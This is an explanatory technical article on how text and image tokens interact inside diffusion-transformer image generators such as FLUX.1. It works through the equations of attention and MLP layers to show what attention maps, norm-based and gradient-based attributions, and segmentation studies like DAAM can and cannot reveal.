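# What attention maps and sparse autoencoders leave unexplained about token interactions in image generators

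## How text and image tokens exchange information in an image generator

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. These three work by diffusion, which means they start from random noise and remove some of it on each of several passes until a picture remains. The network represents both the prompt and the unfinished picture as tokens. A token is one position in the network's input, standing for a piece of the prompt or a patch of the image, and the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token. If the word "red" in a prompt makes a car come out red, the vector at a text token has changed the vectors at many image tokens.

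It is hard to find out how text and image tokens exchange information. Engineers wrote the equations through which tokens can affect one another, but training set the billions of numbers in them, and nobody chose what a given layer does with the word "red". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often use two tools. An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to the others. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rebuilds the vector at one point in the generator from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. What either tool can show depends on the generator's computation, which is simple enough to follow for a single prompt.

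### From "a red car" to a picture

This section uses the prompt "a red car" and the model FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, as its example. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's own brief account of the design. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from the published code.

The prompt is processed by two text encoders, T5 and CLIP, which other developers had already trained. T5 returns a vector for each token. It has 512 token positions, so padding fills nearly all of them for a prompt as short as "a red car." T5 computes each vector in the context of the others, so the vector at "car" may contain information about redness before the generator runs. CLIP returns one pooled vector for the whole prompt.

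In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran diffusion on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. FLUX.1 follows this approach. Its autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at each point. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 points, which the generator groups into patches of two by two. This makes 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Linear layers then bring text and image vectors to a common length of 3,072 numbers. At the start of generation, the image tokens contain only noise.

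Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1 with a method called rectified flow, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) had scaled up for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. Training mixes the latent of a real picture, $x_0$, with noise, $\epsilon$, along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The latent is pure noise at $t=1$ and the encoded picture at $t=0$. The network learns to predict $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate an image, a sampler moves the latent a short way in the opposite direction, $z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v$, and runs the network again. Each such pass is called a denoising step. Batifol and colleagues report that sampling usually takes 50 to 250 network evaluations. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes a faster version, FLUX.1[schnell], which needs only four steps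 because its developers trained it to imitate a slower model. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

Only the latent carries over from one step to the next. Each pass starts again with the original T5 vectors, and Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* that the text is also reset in FLUX.2, the successor model. So if the token at "car" picks up information about the half-formed picture during one step, that information is lost at the next step unless it has changed the latent.

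### What attention does and what the MLP does

The network that makes the prediction is a transformer, a stack of blocks with much the same internal structure. Each block adds its output to the vector at each token and leaves the old contents in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later layers have access to whatever earlier layers added. Writing $h_i$ for the vector at token $i$, and leaving out normalisation, a standard block computes

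$$h'_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h)_i, \qquad h^{\text{next}}_i = h'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_i)$$

Only the attention term can move information between tokens, because it depends on $h$, the vectors at all the tokens, whereas the MLP term depends on $h'_i$ alone.

Attention works through several heads in parallel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard equations. Each head $r$ has four matrices, and three of them turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value:

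$$q_i^r = W_Q^r h_i, \qquad k_j^r = W_K^r h_j, \qquad v_j^r = W_V^r h_j$$

The head compares the query at token $i$ with the key at every token $j$ and converts the scores into weights that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one:

$$A_{ij}^r = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i^r \cdot k_j^r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(q_i^r \cdot k_m^r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O^r$, turns the average into something the residual stream can hold:

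$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)_i = \sum_r W_O^r \sum_j A_{ij}^r\, v_j^r$$

Suppose $i$ is a patch where the bonnet of the car will be and $j$ is the token "red". If the attention weight $A_{ij}^r$ is 0.3, then 30 percent of that head's average comes from "red", and the patch receives $0.3\, W_O^r W_V^r h_j$ from that token. An attention map shows these weights, often averaged over heads, layers and steps.

The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, takes the vector at one token, expands it, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and compresses the result again:

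$$\mathrm{MLP}(h_i) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2$$

In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Newer models use smoother variants. In the models of Esser and colleagues, the middle layer is four times as wide as the residual stream.

Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would collapse into one, and the MLP's response to "red" and "car" together would be the sum of its responses to each, apart from a constant. With $\sigma$, the MLP can respond to the combination itself. Suppose a token's vector has one entry equal to 1 if redness is present and another equal to 1 if a car is present, and a unit in the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{car} - 1.5)$. The unit outputs 0 for redness alone, 0 for a car alone, and 0.5 for both, so its response to a red car can't be predicted from its separate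 responses to redness and to a car. Real units are messier than this invented one, but the nonlinearity lets them respond to combinations too.

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms it within each token. This is also true in transformers that generate images. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that every module of such a network except attention works on one token at a time. The division is slightly imprecise because attention's $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices also transform the information, though only linearly.

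Text can bypass attention in one way. FLUX.1 adds the pooled CLIP vector to an encoding of the denoising step and uses the sum to set scaling factors, shifts and gates inside the blocks. *SHIFT* (2026) distinguishes this pooled route, which acts on all tokens at once, from the token-level text vectors, which go through attention. The prompt "a red car" could tint every patch through the pooled route without changing any attention weights. It is unclear how much text information takes this route. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model based on FLUX.1's design whose developers dropped the pooled route because it brought negligible gains. This is some reason to think such models don't need the route, but it is weaker evidence about FLUX.1 itself, which was trained with the route and may well have learned to use it.

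### Cross-attention and joint attention

Image generators differ in which tokens may draw on which. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent through several resolutions and enlarges it again, and the text enters by cross-attention. In the equation of Rombach and colleagues the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the encoded prompt, $\tau(y)$:

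$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Information passes from text tokens to image tokens but not back, so the vector for the text token "red" is the same at the last layer as at the first. *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023) tripled the size of the U-Net and added a second text encoder but kept this arrangement.

In a U-Net, the cross-attention weights show where "red" enters the image, but not everything it does there. A U-Net consists mostly of convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours, so redness that enters at one patch can spread to the next without further input from the text. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes how convolution and cross-attention alternate, with a residual block followed by a cross-attention block at each resolution.

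Esser and colleagues argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the model is not ideal, and they built Stable Diffusion 3 as a transformer with joint attention. Text and image tokens have separate weight matrices because their vectors are so different, but the model joins them into one sequence for the attention operation, so any token can attend to any other. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer, as the image vectors do. After a few blocks, the vector at "car" contains any information added from the image patches as well as information from the T5 text encoder.

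*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model Qwen-Image, divides the table of joint-attention weights into four parts: text drawing on text, text on image, image on text, and image on image. Cross-attention has only the image-on-text part. Joint attention also changes what a weight means. Under cross-attention, each image patch's weights over the text tokens must sum to one, however irrelevant those tokens are to the patch. Under joint attention, its weights over the text and image tokens together sum to one. A weight of 0.1 on "red" is therefore a tenth of a patch's attention to text in Stable Diffusion 2, but a tenth of its attention to text and image combined in Stable Diffusion 3. On short prompts from the benchmark GenEval, Li and colleagues found that image tokens in Qwen-Image gave a little under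 a quarter of their attention to text on average, and the rest to other image tokens.

FLUX.1 uses joint attention in two kinds of block. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, count 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. A double-stream block is of the Stable Diffusion 3 type, with separate weights for text and image and with the MLP coming after attention. A single-stream block applies the same weights to every token, and it runs attention and the MLP side by side on the same input:

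$$h^{\text{next}}_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h)_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i)$$

In a double-stream block, the MLP can process information that attention has just brought to a token. In a single-stream block it cannot, so an MLP first processes that information in the next block. Black Forest Labs has not documented why it combined the two block types. Greenberg suggests that the single-stream blocks add capacity with little extra computation, but this is a guess. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens, so information gathered by a text token affects the image only if an image token has taken it up before then.

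According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image has 60 double-stream layers with 24 heads each, so every denoising step produces 1,440 separate tables of attention weights. Its text encoder, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, receives the prompt inside a fixed chat template, so the text tokens include some that the user never typed. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer encoder but the same basic way of joining text and image through joint attention.

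### Interactions, and what would explain one

With so many routes open, it helps to fix what a token interaction is. Let it be a change at one token that a change at another token causes. If someone alters token $j$ and runs the network again, the interaction is the difference this makes at token $i$:

$$\Delta_{j \to i} = h_i - h_i^{(j\ \text{altered})}$$

The definition includes indirect effects. "Red" may alter "car", which alters a patch, which alters the patch beside it. The last patch has then interacted with "red", even if no head gave "red" appreciable weight at that patch. Ge and colleagues observe that a model with joint attention has no single layer where text and image exchange information.

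An account of an interaction has to answer three separate questions: where the information comes from, what it contains, and how the network transforms it on arrival. Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head's weights $A$ determine which tokens it moves information from, while the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it reads from their vectors and in what form it delivers it. Either could change while the other stayed the same. A patch on a car's bonnet might therefore attend strongly to "red" and receive information about hue, about grammar, or about the noun's position. Even if it receives a hue, we would still need to know what the next MLP does with that hue at a patch that already represents part of a car. Elhage and colleagues said little about this last step. They worked mainly with small transformers without MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness.

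Attention maps help show where text and image tokens exchange information, and sparse autoencoders help show what information the tokens carry. Mazur and colleagues find that neither method adequately explains how the model transforms this information. They instead use a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP).

How should one judge an answer to any of these questions? It should predict what happens when someone alters the network. Barez and colleagues make this precise. Let $M$ be a score for the behaviour of interest, for instance how red the car is, and let $S$ be some part of the network, such as a head or a feature. Replace the activity of $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h_S$, let the rest of the computation run, and record the effect:

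$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

An interpretability method also gives $S$ an importance score, $a(S,x)$. If the method is faithful, the two numbers should agree across many prompts. This check matters because an explanation can be persuasive without being true. For example, an attention map that highlights the car for the word "car" would look right even if the network didn't use those weights.

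One difficulty with the standard is that the result depends on the reference value. Replacing a head's output with zeros is a different experiment from replacing it with the output from another prompt. Redundancy is a worse problem. If redness reaches the car by two routes and an experimenter cuts one, the car may stay red, which would wrongly suggest that the cut route played no part. A clear effect is therefore stronger evidence than no effect. The explanation will probably also be incomplete, since Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers have identified typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

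Experiments by Ge and colleagues show that interventions can still reveal which route information takes between tokens. They gave FLUX.2 a reference image and an editing instruction that never named the property under study. The reference's colour could reach the new picture directly, through image tokens drawing on the reference, or indirectly, through the text tokens. They blocked each route in turn, at every layer. Colour and style still came through when the direct route was blocked, but mostly did not when the text tokens were cut off from the reference, and a pillow that should have turned red stayed grey. The pattern was reversed for the identity of a particular person. A vision-language model graded the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the reversal. The architecture permits both routes for both kinds of information,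 so finding out which one the network used required blocking them.

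## What an attention weight leaves out, worked from the equations

An attention layer's output depends on two quantities, and an attention map shows only one of them. The other becomes visible if one moves the output projection inside the sum over source tokens, which leaves the result unchanged because the projection is linear:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)_i = \sum_r \sum_j A_{ij}^r\, f_j^r, \qquad f_j^r = W_O^r W_V^r h_j$$

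The written vector $f_j^r$ is what head $r$ would add to a token's residual stream if that token gave all its attention to token $j$. It is the same for every receiving token, and the weight $A_{ij}^r$ determines how much of it is added to token $i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) wrote attention in this form for language models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They pointed out that equating a larger weight with a larger contribution ignores the lengths of the written vectors.

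Over a set $S$ of heads, layers and denoising steps, the map for "red" at image patch $i$ is

$$\mathrm{map}_{\text{red}}(i) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} A_{i,\text{red}}^{s}$$

This formula does not include the written vectors. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such maps as a useful signal of how the prompt's influence is spread over the image, but warns that they are not true outlines of objects. The equations support a further warning that a map does not measure how much a word contributed to a patch.

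### A large weight on a small vector

Suppose each vector a head writes has only two numbers, one for redness and one for the presence of a car. At one patch, a head divides its attention among three tokens: "red", "car" and a filler token such as padding.

| Token | Weight | Written vector | Contribution | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filler | 0.80 | (0.05, 0) | (0.04, 0) | 0.04 |
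| "red" | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| "car" | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 |

The head adds (0.34, 0.20) to the patch. The filler token gets 80 percent of the attention but makes the smallest of the three contributions, about 7 percent of their summed sizes. An attention map would therefore rank the tokens' contributions in the wrong order.

The filler token adds almost no content of its own, but its large weight keeps the other contributions small. Setting its written vector to zero while keeping the weights fixed barely changes the output, from (0.34, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.20). Removing the token before the softmax has a much larger effect, because the remaining weights must again sum to one. They become 0.75 and 0.25, each word's contribution grows fivefold, and the output jumps to (1.5, 1.0). Whether the filler "matters" therefore depends on which of these two experiments is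 meant.

A plausible reason for a network to learn to put most of a head's weight on tokens with very short value vectors is that the weights must sum to one even when no token carries useful information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, shows that the length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted average of the lengths of the value vectors. If most of the weight falls on tokens with very short values, the output is close to zero and the residual stream carries the attending token's old vector forward almost unchanged, so the attention is close to a "no-op".

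Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which they ran on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The token that separates two paragraphs receives very large weights, but its written vectors are short, and its weights and vector lengths have a rank correlation of −0.69 across heads and passages. The correlation is −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for all other tokens, so large weights do not generally fall on short vectors. Within a head, vector lengths typically lie about 22 percent either side of the average, although in the most uneven head they ran from 0.96 to 12.66. If two ordinary words have weights of 0.4 and 0.1, the weights will therefore usually give the right order. The invented example, in which one vector is eighty times as long as another, is closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

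Image generators have heavily attended tokens of this kind too. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. In FLUX.1, the last of the 512 text positions, which holds only padding when the prompt is short, was among the five most attended positions in 23 percent of heads. The bottom-left image patch was among them in 18 percent. Only about 3 to 5 percent of heads concentrated strongly on a single token. The team's interventions include both experiments from the example, lowering a sink's score before the softmax and setting its value vector to zero while leaving the weights alone. Some of the changes at sink positions had little effect on the diffusion models' quality scores. Short written vectors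 would explain this, but so would other heads supplying the same information.

An attention map can also understate the text's contribution. *Seg4Diff* (2025) measured the average length of the value vectors in each layer of Stable Diffusion 3. In some layers, above all the ninth block, the values at text tokens were much longer than those at image tokens. If a word and a neighbouring patch had equal weights in such a layer, the word would probably contribute more. It might not, because the vectors were measured before the output projection, which can stretch some directions and shrink others.

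### Heads that cancel

Averaging over heads creates a separate problem, which would remain even if all written vectors had the same length. Let two heads each put a weight of 0.5 on "red". One writes (1, 0), which adds redness, and the other writes (−1, 0), which removes it:

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(-1,0) = (0,0)$$

The averaged map shows 0.5 on "red", but the patch receives nothing from that token. If both heads wrote (1, 0), the patch would receive (1, 0), and the map would still show 0.5. The map is the same in both cases because it averages the heads' attention weights without applying each head's own $W_O W_V$.

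Averaging over layers raises the same difficulty. A head in a late block may remove the redness that an earlier head wrote, but the blocks in between will already have used it. So "red" had an effect, even though the two contributions sum to zero. The equation shows that an averaged map could not reveal this opposition between heads, but how often it occurs in a real generator has to be measured.

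### What happens before and after the weighted sum

Attention weights also leave out the patch's own vector, which the layer keeps by computing $h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h)_i$. Suppose the patch in the first example holds (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The head's output has a length of about 0.39, so it moves the patch only slightly, even though the attention looked decisive in the map.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in BERT. They split each token's new vector exactly into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, and compared the lengths of the two parts. By attention weights alone, other tokens account for 97.1 percent on average. Including the written vectors lowers this figure to 85.2 percent, adding the residual path lowers it to 22.3 percent, and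 adding the normalisation that follows lowers it to 18.8 percent.

These percentages should not be applied to image generators. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and for most tokens the right output is the token itself, so it makes sense for the model to preserve much of each token's vector. An image patch, by contrast, starts as noise and has to become part of a car. A small share in one layer can also add up over the 57 blocks of FLUX.1. Attention weights in image generators should still be unable to show how large an update is relative to the vector it changes. In FLUX.1, the size of the update also depends on gates that vary with the denoising step, so the same weight on the same written vector can have a large effect at one step and a small one at another.

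The label on a map is also open to doubt, because a map for "red" is a map for a position in the sequence. That position may lose some of its importance as T5 and the earlier joint-attention blocks mix the tokens. Li and colleagues even describe the fixed template tokens in Qwen-Image as registers that hold the prompt's meaning.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found evidence in language models that such mixing weakens the link between weights and words. They compared each word's attention weight with a gradient-based measure of its importance for the model's answer. One type of model used a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the sentence in both directions before attention acts. The other processed each word separately. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 without it. On hospital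 notes about anaemia, the figures were about 0.42 and 0.81. The lower correlations are more relevant to image generators because their text encoders mix words thoroughly, though neither type of model was a transformer.

A map also doesn't show why a token received its weight. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. From the weights 0.80 and 0.15, one can infer only that the filler's scaled score exceeded that of "red" by $\ln(0.80/0.15)$, or about 1.7. "Red" may have matched the patch's query very well while the filler matched it even better, or every token may have matched badly.

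A patch can match a word because of what it depicts or where it is in the image. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a test for matching by position in models with cross-attention, where each image token contains a fixed code for its position. The test uses a head's query and key matrices to compute the score that this code alone would produce with each text feature, without generating an image. It then checks whether the scores rise steadily across the image in the direction a spatial relation names. In a head that passes, patches on one side of the image attend to a word because of their position, whatever they depict. *Seg4Diff* found signs of both kinds of matching in Stable Diffusion 3. In some layers the queries and keys fell into groups by meaning, and in others they mostly reflected position. Two heads could therefore produce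 the same map over a car for different reasons, and their maps would differ if the car moved.

How the MLP after attention responds to a contribution depends on what else the token's vector contains, and attention weights don't measure that response.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers have debated some of these doubts in the context of language models. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace's most striking evidence came from a search for alternative weights. They took a trained model with a single attention layer, held everything except the attention weights fixed, and looked for weights that were as different as possible from the trained ones but left the answer nearly unchanged. They often found them. For one negative film review, the trained weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. The two words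 can't both be the main reason for the score, so a map of the weights is a poor guide to that reason.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights freely for each text, whereas a model computes its weights with a component that it learned together with all the others. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the weights on all of them feed into one number, so many combinations unsurprisingly give the same result. As a harder test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original's answers while using different, "adversarial" weights. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed every word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial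 ones, so the original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. The anaemia notes, one of the four datasets, were an exception, as the simpler model scored 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the adversarial ones.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and they confirmed that models with very different weights can give the same answers on some tasks. They advised against treating a map as the only faithful account of a decision, but held that it may be one of several plausible accounts. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, later considered only tasks where weights do agree with measured importance, and still concluded from experiments with human subjects that attention fails as an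 explanation. However, they tested whether maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, not whether the maps are correct.

Part of Jain and Wallace's argument follows from arithmetic and so applies to image generators. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. If the tokens sufficiently outnumber the entries in a value vector, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same average. FLUX.1 has 1,536 text and image tokens for a 512 by 512 pixel picture, and value vectors in transformers usually have around a hundred entries. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies too, since the generator computes one particular set of weights and may be unable to produce most of the others. But one can't infer from a head's output that a given weight was necessary for it.

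### Proposed repairs and their limits

The most direct repair is to put the missing vector back. In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing the weight with the length of the whole contribution, which for several heads is

$$N_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_r A_{ij}^r f_j^r \Big\rVert$$

In the first example, this norm-weighted attention gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.20, which is the right order. In the example with opposed heads, it correctly gives zero if one adds the heads' contributions before measuring the length. Measuring each head separately and then averaging would give 0.5, which is wrong in the same way as the attention map.

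Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on translation from German to English, where human annotators had marked which words correspond. They picked the source word with the largest weight, or with the largest contribution, and counted the errors. Using contributions instead of weights lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0 percent, averaged over five training runs. In a version of the model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the rate fell from 38.7 to 26.3 percent. GIZA++, an established word-alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0 percent. The norm therefore captures information that the weights miss, at least in a task where each word has a fairly clear counterpart.

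The norm still leaves out direction. If "red" contributes (0.3, 0) to a patch and "green" contributes (−0.3, 0), each scores 0.3, but they cancel and the patch receives nothing. The norm also treats all directions as equally important, though later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and ignore a large change in another. The doubt about labels also remains, because the method starts from whatever vector the position of "red" holds by then.

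Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, addressed indirect influence instead. A row of attention weights is non-negative and sums to one, so one can treat it as a set of probabilities for moving from one token to another. Starting with all the probability on one token, each further hop multiplies by the same attention matrix:

$$p_{n+1}^{\top} = p_n^{\top} A$$

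Suppose a patch gives no attention to "red" but 0.6 to a neighbouring patch, which gives 0.5 to "red". After two hops, "red" has a score of at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After many hops, the scores usually settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on the starting token. Erel and colleagues use these steady-state scores to rank all the tokens and call the ranking TokenRank. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, uses the same idea. Two-hop maps also pick out objects in FLUX more accurately than ordinary attention maps. In image classifiers, hiding the tokens that TokenRank places highest reduced accuracy faster than hiding those with the most direct attention. The difference was clear for DINOv2 but marginal for a standard vision transformer.

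The hops, however, do not correspond to steps in the network. All tokens in a layer update at the same time from the vectors that entered it, so the patch can't receive redness through its neighbour within that layer. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention itself implements only direct influence. A real second hop would happen in the next layer, with different weights, after the output projection and usually an MLP had altered the information. The method also needs a square matrix, which joint attention provides but cross-attention does not.

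It uses no written vectors either. If every token gave 0.80 of its attention to the filler token, the steady state would put exactly 0.80 on the filler, however little the filler wrote. The residual path drops out as well. Erel and colleagues show that mixing the attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix, a common way to represent that path, leaves the steady state unchanged:

$$p^{\top}A = p^{\top} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p^{\top}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A) = p^{\top}$$

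The same holds for any other proportion, as long as attention's share is not zero. TokenRank would therefore be the same in a layer that overwrites its tokens as in one that hardly changes them.

Gradients offer a way to dispense with attention weights altogether. Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, needed a substitute for attention maps because they had replaced the attention layers of image classifiers with other modules, which have no attention matrix. They scored the interaction from input token $j$ to output token $i$ by asking how fast the output changes as the input changes:

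$$M_{ij} = \sum_{d} \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,d}} \sum_{k} u_{i,k} \right|$$

Here $x_{j,d}$ is entry $d$ of the input vector at token $j$, and $u_{i,k}$ is entry $k$ of one head's output at token $i$, before the final projection. The formula applies to any differentiable module, including attention, and reflects both which tokens the module draws from and what it does with them.

Some of this formula's weaknesses come from details that a different formula could avoid. It adds up the output's entries before taking the derivative, so if an input raises one entry and lowers another by the same amount, the score is zero although the output has changed. It also leaves out the output projection. Ren and colleagues average the maps over a batch of images, which removes what is particular to each image.

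Two other limits are harder to remove. Kobayashi and colleagues noted that the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its terms is the weight, regardless of the term's size. If one holds the attention weights fixed in the first example, gradient scores for the filler, "red" and "car" are in the ratio 0.80 to 0.15 to 0.05, which reproduces the attention map's ranking. If one lets the weights vary, the gradient registers changes in the scores, but it gives only a local slope. In a patch where "red" has a weight of 0.001, the slope of that weight with respect to its scaled score is also about 0.001. Raising the score by 10 brings the weight to 0.96 under the softmax, whereas a linear estimate from the slope gives roughly 0.011. A gradient map would therefore show almost no interaction at a point where a large enough change to the prompt could turn the patch red.

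Measuring the effect of a finite change requires making the change. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed the 196 tokens of an image one at a time and recorded how much a classifier's confidence fell. This method takes one run of the network per token and measures each token's effect only while all the others are present. Redundancy can therefore mislead here too, since each word might score close to zero in a prompt with both "red" and "scarlet".

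## Studies that compare attention maps with the finished picture

An attention map doesn't show what a word contributes to a patch, but it may still correctly show where in the picture the word belongs. Researchers can check this by laying the map over the image. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a match: a model can't generate a dog on a sofa without determining which pixels belong to each, so it must hold information about location somewhere. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that a map and an object share divided by the total area they cover together. If a map covers 100 patches, the object covers 80 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120, or 50 percent. Mean IoU averages this over many objects or classes.

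### One heat map per word

Tang, Liu and colleagues developed a method in *What the DAAM* (2023, first released in 2022) to find which parts of an image each word influences most. Much later work uses this method as a benchmark. It relies on attention weights, which are available from a single run. Gradients would have required a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every denoising step, and in pilot experiments even small changes to the input produced very different images.

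Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), works on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where text enters by cross-attention. At each denoising step, each head in each cross-attention layer gives every position in the latent a weight on every word. One head's weights on "monkey", laid out by position, form a small, coarse image. The layers work at different resolutions: in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, a cell in a 16 by 16 grid stands for 32 by 32 pixels, and a cell in a 64 by 64 grid for 8 by 8. DAAM enlarges all the grids to the same size by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through neighbouring values. It then adds them up over denoising steps $t$, layers $\ell$ and heads $r$:

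$$D_w(x,y) = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{r} \tilde A^{\,t,\ell,r}_{(x,y),\,w}$$

Here $\tilde A$ is an enlarged grid of weights on word $w$. Adding the grids instead of averaging them changes only the scale. To make a yes-or-no mask, DAAM keeps the positions where the sum is at least a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the map's highest value. Because this threshold is relative to each map's own maximum, every word gets a mask, however little attention it received overall.

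To test the masks, Tang and colleagues generated 500 images from ordinary photo captions and 500 from captions in which they swapped the nouns to make unlikely scenes. Annotators outlined the countable nouns by hand. With $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM reached a mean IoU of 58.8 percent on the ordinary scenes and 62.2 percent on the unlikely ones. A mask covering the whole image scored 20.6 and 24.0. CLIPSeg, a model trained on human outlines, scored 67.0 and 64.5, so DAAM came fairly close without that training. DAAM also did about as well as STEGO, which learns to segment without labels (61.3 and 56.6), though DAAM had the advantage of being given the nouns to look for.

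Words like "running" have no outline to compare a map with, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate maps on a five-point scale from bad to excellent. Raters scored maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives at about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues say they wanted to show plausibility, which is a modest standard, and concede that a map for "quickly" could equally well pass for a map of "running".

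They then compared the maps of grammatically related words in 1,000 captions. Maps for verbs tended to contain the maps for their objects. Surprisingly, the maps for adjectives spread more widely than the maps for the nouns they described. On average, 78 percent of the noun's map lay inside the adjective's, but only 62 percent of the adjective's lay inside the noun's. The maps of an adjective and its noun had a mean IoU of 51.1 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for unrelated words. An overlap of about half between the maps for "red" and "car" is therefore very weak evidence that the model has attached the colour to the car.

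### Comparing outputs instead of weights

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) moved from U-Nets to FLUX.1[schnell] and compared attention's output vectors instead of its weights. A user names a few concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. T5 turns each into a vector, and the method runs these concept tokens through the double-stream blocks alongside the image and prompt tokens, using the model's own matrices for text. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens don't attend to them, so the picture doesn't change.

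Let $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ be the attention output at image patch $i$, before the output projection, and $o_c$ the output at concept token $c$. The map for the concept is

$$\mathrm{map}_c(i) = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(o_i \cdot o_{c'})}$$

A patch scores highly for "dragon" if its output resembles the output at the "dragon" token more than it resembles the others. Helbling and colleagues average the resulting maps over the last ten double-stream layers. Their main test used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object. They added noise to each photograph, up to the midpoint of the denoising schedule, and passed it through the model.

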